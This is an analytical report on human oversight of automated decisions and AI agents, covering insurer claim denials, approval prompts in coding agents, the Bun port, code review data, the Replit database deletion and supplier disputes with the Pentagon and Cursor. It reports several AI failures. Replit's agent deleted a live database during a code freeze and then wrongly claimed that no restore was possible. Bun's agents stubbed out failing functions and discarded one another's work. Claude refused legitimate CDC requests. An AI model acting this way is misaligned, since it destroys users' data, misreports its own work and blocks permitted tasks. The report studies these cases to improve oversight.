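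If coverage ends while patients in a nursing facility still need care, they must leave or pay for the care themselves while they appeal. Medicare's appeals process has four levels: an independent review organisation, a second review by the same organisation, an administrative law judge and the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs completed it. They allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial soon after a patient won, and paid the few claims that got close to the final level, so that no case could reach court. Patients must normally finish the process before suing, but Tunheim waived that requirement because, if the allegations were true, finishing would be practically impossible and patients would suffer harm that later payment could not repair.

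### Testing whether a reviewer is real

Ben Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a system "quasi-automation" when it is fully automated except that a human rubber-stamps the results. His examples are people who must take over from a self-driving car, border police who search the passengers an algorithm picks out, and Facebook's content moderators. His seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation can be applied to the medical directors at both insurers, although the evidence comes from critics in one case and from the company's own lawyers in the other.

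| Criterion | Cigna's PxDx doctors, according to ProPublica | naviHealth's medical directors, according to UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 1.2 seconds per denial on average | Not stated |
| Qualifications | Doctors, one with over 30 years at Cigna | Licensed doctors with 8 to 12 weeks of training |
| Legal liability if the decision is wrong | Unclear, but a doctor's name is on the letter | Unclear |
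| Support | Not reported | Continuing training from specialists |
| Who adapts to whom | Doctors sign batches of claims that software has flagged | Doctors receive cases from coordinators |
| Access to information | No patient file | The patient's clinical information |
| Authority to disagree, and regular use of it | No sign that they used it | Authority to approve or refuse, but no figures on its use |

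On this evidence, the PxDx doctors come close to pure quasi-automation. Wagner doubted that European border guards could make a real decision in the average of 12 seconds they have for each traveller, which is ten times as long as Cigna's doctors took. The doctors were well qualified, but a law that only required a licensed physician to sign each denial would have changed nothing, because licensed physicians were already signing them.

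If UnitedHealth's description is right, its medical directors do much better, mainly because they read the clinical information. Two of the missing figures would help test that description: how long the directors spend on a case, and how often they approve care that a coordinator has referred as doubtful. The approval rate, like any agreement rate, would prove little by itself, but a low rate combined with very short reviews would be hard to attribute to good referrals.

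Wagner does not set thresholds or say how much weight each criterion should have. His third criterion is weaker than the rest. He treats heavy personal liability as a sign that the human is there to take the blame, but surgeons carry heavy liability too and make real decisions. Liability is suspicious mainly when the human also has too little time or information. He proposes applying the rules for fully automated decisions to quasi-automated ones, so that companies gain no legal advantage from adding a powerless reviewer. He hopes that employers would then give reviewers enough time and training to do the job.

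### Requiring a doctor's own judgement

American rules have tended to specify what the reviewer must do. California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims when Cigna was using PxDx. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's law, which expects them to be objective and flexible in each case. Some Cigna executives had wondered whether such fast denials were legal, but a former official said the company's lawyers approved the idea. Federal regulations require Medicare Advantage plans to consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes when deciding whether care is necessary.

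Arizona now requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer can issue it. The requirement, set out in the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), has been in force since 1 July 2026 and also applies when an insurer directly refuses to authorise care in advance. The medical director must use "independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". Julie Willoughby, who sponsored the bill, said it ensured that "a doctor, not a computer, is making medical decisions", Fox News reported.

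The law does not mention computers or AI. An earlier version of the Arizona bill would have banned using artificial intelligence to deny claims that involve medical judgement, but the final text dropped the ban. This may have made the law more effective against a system like PxDx. Cigna could have argued that a list of procedures and diagnoses is not artificial intelligence, whereas "any other source" covers a list, a forecast or a manager's instruction. The earlier version also required individual review of each claim involving medical judgement, but the final law covers only denials, so insurers can still approve claims automatically.

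Signing 50 denials at once would be very hard to defend as individual review, but the law sets no minimum review time. It also does not expressly require the doctor to open the patient's file or the insurer to record how often its doctors disagree with the software. The word "solely" leaves the same gap as in Article 22, because a doctor who glances at one page of notes could claim not to have relied on the software alone.

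Arizona's budget analysts could not estimate the law's impact, according to a fact sheet from the Arizona Legislature, and the law has not been in force long enough to show much. If it works, that may be more because reviews are expensive than because medical judgement improves. Once each denial needs a real review costing a few hundred dollars, an insurer may go back to paying for cheap tests, as Cigna did before PxDx. Regulators could check for this by comparing the number of low-cost denials before and after July 2026, without having to assess any doctor's reasoning.

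Arizona's law is unlikely to help patients like those suing UnitedHealth. Tunheim reasoned that federal standards displace state rules on how Medicare Advantage plans decide what to cover, and Arizona's requirement is such a rule.

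## AI coding agents: approving actions one by one

Programmers who use Claude Code, an AI coding agent made by Anthropic, approve its actions one at a time unless they change the default settings. They have far more chances to stop a mistake than Cigna's medical directors had, who could sign 50 denials in ten seconds, but they also have far more prompts to click through. Many turn the prompts off as they gain experience. Whether they lose control by doing so depends on what else can stop the agent.

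### From a task to a merged change

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. For example, a programmer might type, "The sign-up page rejects addresses with a plus sign. Fix it." The model first requests a search of the project's files. A program on the programmer's computer runs the search and sends the result back to the model, which then proposes an edit and requests a test run. If the test results show a failure, the model proposes another edit. The cycle ends when the model outputs a question or a message that the task is finished, or when it is interrupted.

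Anthropic calls one such run a turn. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. On many teams, the finished work then becomes a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the new code into the main version. A colleague can comment on the proposal, approve it or refuse it.

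The programmer is the operator, the employer is the deployer, and the company that provides the agent is the supplier. Together they hold at least seven control points, listed here in the order they usually come up.

| Control point | What someone can settle there | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the agent should do and what it should leave alone | Programmer |
| Credentials | Which files, databases and accounts the agent's commands can reach | Employer, or the supplier's defaults |
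| Approval prompt | Whether one proposed action goes ahead | Programmer |
| Interruption | Whether work in progress continues | Programmer |
| Tests | Whether the code behaves correctly in the cases someone thought to check | Whoever wrote the tests |
| Review before merging | Whether the change enters the main version | A colleague or an AI reviewer |
| Undo | Whether anyone can restore the earlier state | Employer or supplier |

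Limiting an agent's credentials can make impossible some actions that an instruction would only make less likely. An agent without access to the customer database can't delete customer records from it, whatever text the model produces.

Undo is the last control point, and it affects how much the earlier ones matter. A programmer can let a bad edit through and reverse it an hour later, but can't recall an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions that agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of just under a million. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not tell which were only tests.

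### Approving less and interrupting more

New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions.

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a figure of 93 percent for how often users approve the permission prompts they see. That rate could reflect either carelessness or careful review. Someone who has clicked "yes" hundreds of times without harm may stop reading the prompts, in which case turning them off removes little actual review. But a careful programmer would also approve 93 percent of the prompts if that share of the proposed actions were fine.

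Anthropic prefers the other interpretation, that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for when the agent needs correcting. The reasons for interrupting give this some support. Most commonly, in 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which would be hard to do without following the work. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

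The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of turns doesn't by itself show that total intervention held steady, though. A user who sees prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, so turning the prompts off converts some refusals into interruptions. Suppose a turn contains five actions and the user refuses 7 percent of actions, independently. She would refuse at least one action in about 30 percent of turns. If she then switched to automatic approval and interrupted 9 percent of turns, she would be intervening much less than before. Real refusals probably cluster, so the true figure could be well below 30 percent.

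Anthropic did not report how often people interrupt in sessions where they have turned approval off, so the extra interruptions could be coming from users who kept the prompts. It acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step. The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more.

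The figures make it unlikely that most experienced users stop watching altogether, but they don't measure whether those users catch important mistakes. A supplier could test this with volunteers by inserting harmless but clearly wrong actions into some sessions and comparing how often people stopped them with and without approval prompts.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since an agent that stops less often is more useful to its customers. Even so, the insurers' signatures suggest that the company is right about routine approvals. Anthropic's argument is weakest for irreversible actions, because a programmer who sees a deletion happening is already too late to prevent it. If the agent asked for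 approval only before irreversible actions, and the 0.8 percent estimate held, the programmer would see a prompt for about one action in 125 and might still read the prompts. This would require a reliable way to recognise those actions in advance, which is harder than counting them afterwards.

Anthropic's training also affects when users get a say, because Claude Code can stop to ask them. It does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11 percent of these stops were to get approval before acting. The most common reason, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches, which gives the user more influence than a yes-or-no prompt. But the user gets this choice only when Claude Code stops to ask, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

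### The Bun port: a million lines and one engineer

In some projects, nobody could approve each action or even read all the results. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such project. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and builds JavaScript software. It was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and their mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes, so in May 2026 Sumner used Claude to translate Bun into Rust.

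Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. One engineer, Sumner, supervised the port, which took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at one line a second without sleeping would have taken Sumner 11.7 days, slightly longer than the whole project.

Sumner read a lot of the code, comparing the Zig with the Rust, but most of his decisions were about the process that produced it. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, which became a written guide for the agents. He then tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

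When something went wrong, he changed the procedure instead of correcting the code by hand. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a folder began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's work, so he changed their instructions to forbid those commands. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, agents replaced some failing functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. Instructions were enough in both cases. But some of Bun's tests could use up the machine's memory or start thousands of processes. He wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" for those tests, so he had the operating system enforce the limits.

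Much of the checking relied on Bun's existing tests, which were written in a third language, TypeScript, and so could run on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made over a million separate checks. The agents wrote the translation in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, so most of the 11 days went on getting it to compile and pass the tests. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and tried a number of commands himself. The people who wrote those tests over the previous years had therefore decided much of what would count as a correct port before it began.

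Tests catch only the faults they are written to detect, and this port introduced 19 known regressions, or new faults in things that had worked before. In one, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from the released version, so the step ran only in the developers' version. Two AI reviewers and the full set of tests missed the error. Sumner reports that the team has fixed all 19 regressions, and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

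He also kept merging separate from releasing. He merged the port on 14 May, when he was confident enough to commit to it but not to ship it. Claude Code began using the Rust version in a release on 17 June, and Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found convincing signs of it in his own copy. The five weeks between the merge and the release gave the team another chance to find faults before most users depended on the code.

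The method suited this job unusually well. The agents had an old program to match, which they would not have when building a new feature. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, so he could recognise a bad translation. However, the writing and reviewing agents were all copies of Claude, so they may have shared blind spots that a human reviewer or a different model would not have. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He is frank about the failures, but outsiders have checked only parts of his account.

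### What flat revert rates can hide

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused much of the increase but perhaps not all of it, since developers chose when to start using the tools. The paper's more cautious estimate of AI's effect is a rise of about 46 percent.

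Review had changed a great deal, but the usual warning signs did not show it. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
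| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests also roughly tripled, so the percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Of these, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number that people did review rose from 89 to about 211. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, though some of those may have followed a careful reading.

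The stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a company that makes approval easier will merge more changes, good and bad alike. Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after merging and don't depend on the reviewer. If the thinner review had let through many obviously broken changes, developers should have been reverting a larger share of what they merged. He and colleagues therefore see evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a revert requires someone to notice the fault and decide that removing the change is the best fix. A slow leak of customer data, or code that nobody will understand next year, might never lead to a revert.

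The results also don't show how useful the missing human reviews had been. Those reviews may have rarely caught anything, the AI reviewers may have caught the same faults, or the faults may be there but not yet found. To find out which is true, the company could send a random sample of AI-approved changes to engineers with time to read them properly, and count the faults they find.

Late in the study, the company decided to route pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some changes could be merged with no person involved. Programmers could presumably still ask a colleague for an opinion, but the colleague's workload had doubled. The target was based on merged pull requests, so catching a fault in review earned nobody credit.

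Studies of other organisations disagree about how common unreviewed merging is. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merges almost nothing unreviewed, and that the rate of unreviewed merging for agents' work is falling. The disagreement may come partly from how the second study counts: it calculates a rate for each project before combining them, so a few huge projects with little review cannot dominate the result. It also found that projects which do skip reviews merged 69 percent of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that teams save their attention for riskier code.

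*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent. But people had reviewed only about half of these contributors' work in early 2024, before agents were in use, so the agents probably worsened an existing lack of review. In repositories active throughout, the rate for these contributors fell only to 40 percent.

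### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin, who is not a professional programmer, had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything. Nine days into the project, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr counted eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

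Most of the details come from Lemkin, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, lists the deletion as having "reportedly" happened. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The agent's later messages attributed it to panic after some database queries returned no results. A model's explanation of its earlier output is weak evidence of what caused that output, so it is safer to ask which control point could have prevented the loss.

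Lemkin's instruction failed. He had forbidden changes and, according to Fortune (2025), told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but the freeze was only text in a conversation. Nothing in Replit's system enforced it, so repeating it a twelfth time probably would not have helped.

An enforced approval prompt might have stopped the deletion if Lemkin had understood what he was approving. But he hadn't realised that the version he was testing and the live app used the same database, so a request to clear some tables could have looked like tidying up test data. He would have had the authority to refuse but no clear reason to. After more than 100 hours of work, he might also have approved the request without reading it.

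Interrupting would have required very fast reactions, since the loss took "seconds" according to the agent's own message. Tests and review before merging would not have applied, because they check code before it goes into use, and this command acted directly on live data.

If the agent's credentials had given it access only to a test database, the same command would have destroyed only test data, whatever Lemkin had typed and however tired he was. Replit had ruled this out by designing the product to use one database for both testing and live data. Lemkin never knowingly accepted that arrangement. A professional developer might have asked about it, but Replit was selling to people who were not professional developers.

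Within days, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the two databases, improve its restore function and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app and the editor now use separate databases. SaaStr welcomed the separation but pointed out that a planning mode still doesn't enforce a code freeze.

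Undo limited the damage, though Lemkin nearly didn't use it. The agent, which had caused the loss, generated a message saying that a restore was impossible in this case, and Lemkin at first relied on that message. As The Stack reported, Replit's documentation described a restore function that also reversed database changes, but the agent had no access to that documentation. Lemkin tried the restore anyway and got the data back. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim from the start.

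## Limits set by AI suppliers: Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI and Cursor

Jason Lemkin wanted his coding agent to obey a limit that Replit's product didn't enforce. In 2026 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, objected to limits that a supplier had set. It wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool, because SpaceX had bought the company that makes it. Both disputes were between large organisations, but many of the people who lost a tool, or expected to lose one, had no say in them.

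### What a supplier can still do after the sale

Most customers don't have a copy of the AI model they pay for. They send requests to computers run by the supplier or a cloud company, so the supplier keeps some control over what they get, much as Fujitsu could access a branch's accounts long after installing Horizon. The supplier's terms of use forbid certain uses, and the model's training makes it refuse some requests regardless of the terms. Monitoring software can flag or block requests as they arrive. The supplier can also update the model, retire an old version or withdraw a customer's access.

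A customer can avoid much of this by running an open-weight model. The supplier of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so customers can run it on their own computers.

| Means of control | What a customer can see | What a customer can do about it | What changes with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The full text, before signing | Negotiate, if the contract is large enough | A licence may still set limits, but the supplier can't switch off the copy |
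| Trained refusals | The refusals, but not the training behind them | Ask for a version that refuses less | The refusals come with the model, but the customer can retrain it |
| Monitoring | Usually only the requests it blocks | Ask the supplier to lift a block | The supplier sees nothing |
| Updates | Version names and any change in test results | Stay on a dated version while the supplier offers it | The customer decides when to update |
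| Retirement | The announced date | Test a replacement and move to it | The old version keeps working |
| Withdrawal of access | The notice period in the contract | Negotiate, sue or change supplier | The supplier can withhold only future versions |

The customer then has to pay for computers and staff, and do its own monitoring. It also can't use any model whose supplier keeps the weights private.

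Retiring a model gets less attention than refusals, but it affects every customer who stays long enough. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 would stop working in its programming interface on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Programs that request them after that date get an error message. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop on the same day. OpenAI's suggested replacement for GPT-5 mini costs $1 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, up from $0.25, and $5 per million of output, up from $2. A company that had spent months checking GPT-5 mini's accuracy on its own cases would have to check the replacement too, and six months is enough time for that only if someone there sees the announcement.

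### What Anthropic controlled at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's unusual arrangement left Anthropic with few of these means. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the arrangement worked, mostly from evidence the government did not dispute.

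After delivering each model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Monitoring software scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The Pentagon also largely controlled updates, because each new version was a whole new model that the Pentagon and the cloud companies tested before approving.

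That left the training and the terms of use. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called these prohibitions a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. Pentagon staff could have broken it without Anthropic finding out.

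Trained refusals had caused trouble elsewhere in the government. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because requests about dangerous diseases can resemble requests for help in spreading them. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix this. A small laboratory with the same problem might not have gotten that help and might have had to find another model.

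### From a contract clause to a ban

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the same two restrictions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision, so an exception for Anthropic would have violated a general policy.

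Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

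At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and covered Pentagon purchasing. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

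Civilian agencies had taken no part in the dispute, but some of their staff had to stop using Claude without a phase-out. The federal personnel office blocked it immediately, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it within days, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used it.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently.

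| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
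| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin had ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the appeal judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in military purchasing during a war.

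In August Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The only explanation for the designation was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with Michael's email and with the threat to declare Anthropic's services essential. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

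The D.C. Circuit based its decision on Claude's training. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority found Anthropic was "manipulating" Claude's design and operation by building restrictions into it, and held that the law did not require a bad motive. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the judges wrote, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since her case concerned a different law. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

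The two courts examined different control points. Lin considered what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it, which according to the evidence was nothing. The D.C. Circuit considered what Anthropic had done before delivery and might do in a later version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also cited past refusals, though Anthropic had since resolved them.

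The majority's point about training is factually sound, because a model that Anthropic trains to refuse certain requests will still refuse them when Anthropic has no access to it. But the same is true of any supplier that trains a model to decline harmful requests, so on this reading the law could cover most of the industry. The defence secretary must also find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. These conditions might protect other companies if courts applied them strictly. In a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

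That petition, filed on 13 October, asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned three major rulings of this kind since 2018. For now, contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work, although the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

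### Who should decide on lawful military use?

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, elected leaders and their appointees command the armed forces within those laws, and voters can remove those leaders. A contract that forbids a lawful use lets Anthropic, a company nobody elected, add a rule that Congress did not pass. An officer would then have to consider both the law and what the company meant by "mass surveillance".

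Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, makes the practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. During an attack there might be no time to call. The exception would then be like the cut-out switches on flight 302, available on paper but too slow to help. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy, so the two sides may have understood the offer differently.

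Anthropic's best argument is that it was describing what its product could safely do. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Similarly, a crane manufacturer can refuse to certify a crane for loads it hasn't tested without claiming to run the building site.

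This works better for weapons than for surveillance. Tests could show whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and the answer may change as models improve. On surveillance, Anthropic argued mainly that the people who wrote existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. That may well be right, but it is a view about what the law should be, and an AI company has no special authority on that.

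The Pentagon's argument also has a gap. It explains why the Pentagon might refuse to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but not why companies with military contracts should have to stop unrelated business with Anthropic, as Hegseth first announced. Michael has since made a narrower case. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying on 20 November that the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which the Pentagon's suppliers need. If so, a contractor's use of Claude could affect what the Pentagon receives. But neither activity is among the two restrictions Anthropic insisted on keeping, according to the California court's account, so Michael may have been describing earlier terms or reading the two restrictions broadly.

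### OpenAI, SpaceX and the developers using Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose between AI models from several companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply Cursor with models, with a proposed cut-off date of 12 November.

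OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both companies. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor or its users of breaking any terms, and it acknowledged that developers would be most affected.

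OpenAI's contract let it cancel only for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. If OpenAI had waited to see whether SpaceX misbehaved, it could have lost that option, so the early notice is easier to defend. But OpenAI also sells a rival coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into a means of competing. Distrust and commercial advantage both gave OpenAI reason to withdraw, and it is unclear from the decision alone which mattered more.

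The notice gave developers 76 days, the longest period the contract provided for. During that time they would keep the existing models but would not get new ones, such as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship. After the cut-off, a developer could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by opening an OpenAI account and connecting it with a personal key. A personal key would not have replaced everything, because several of Cursor's most convenient features depend on access that runs through Cursor itself (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*). An employee might also have needed permission to send company code through a new account.

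OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of that month, and on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product and adds the GPT-6 family. The agreement has stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company has disclosed the financial terms, and OpenAI has said little about the protections.

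Developers who ignored the announcement therefore lost little except early access to new models, while those who rebuilt their workflows did so for a deadline that passed without effect. They could not have known which choice was wiser, because the outcome depended on negotiations they couldn't see, and they still can't judge how likely another cut-off is. A developer running an open-weight model on their own computer would have avoided this problem, but SpaceX taking over Cursor might still have disrupted their work.

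Cursor's users got a warning, unlike the personnel office staff who lost Claude overnight. The customer's own leadership withdrew the staff's access. An open-weight model would not have protected them, because Trump could have ordered agencies to stop using that too.

### Meaningful human control

Both disputes raise the question of whether a supplier's limit keeps people in control of a system or takes control away from them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers a way to approach this question. Diplomats and campaigners had been demanding "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it was. The paper adapts John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions to derive two conditions for such control.

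The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts changed, its behaviour should change too. The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

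Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a fully automatic system could meet both. A system can also fail with a person in the loop. A doctor signed Cigna's PxDx denials, but they did not track the facts that mattered, because they would have been the same whatever was in the patient's file.

Suppose enemy soldiers raise their hands in front of a drone that chooses its own targets. A drone that tracks the relevant reasons would hold its fire. Amodei's claim that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such work implies that a drone using Claude might fire. If he is right, Anthropic's limit supports meaningful human control by keeping Claude out of a job in which it would fail the tracking condition. But if thorough Pentagon tests showed that the drone did hold its fire, the limit would block a system that met the condition, and Anthropic's judgement would replace that of the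 people responsible for the operation.

Trained refusals can fail the tracking condition in a way that contract terms don't. When Claude refused the Centers for Disease Control's prompts, it was following neither the agency's reasons nor those of Anthropic, which wanted the agency to be able to do its work. People can consider unforeseen facts when they interpret a contract, whereas a trained refusal depends on how well the training anticipated the case.

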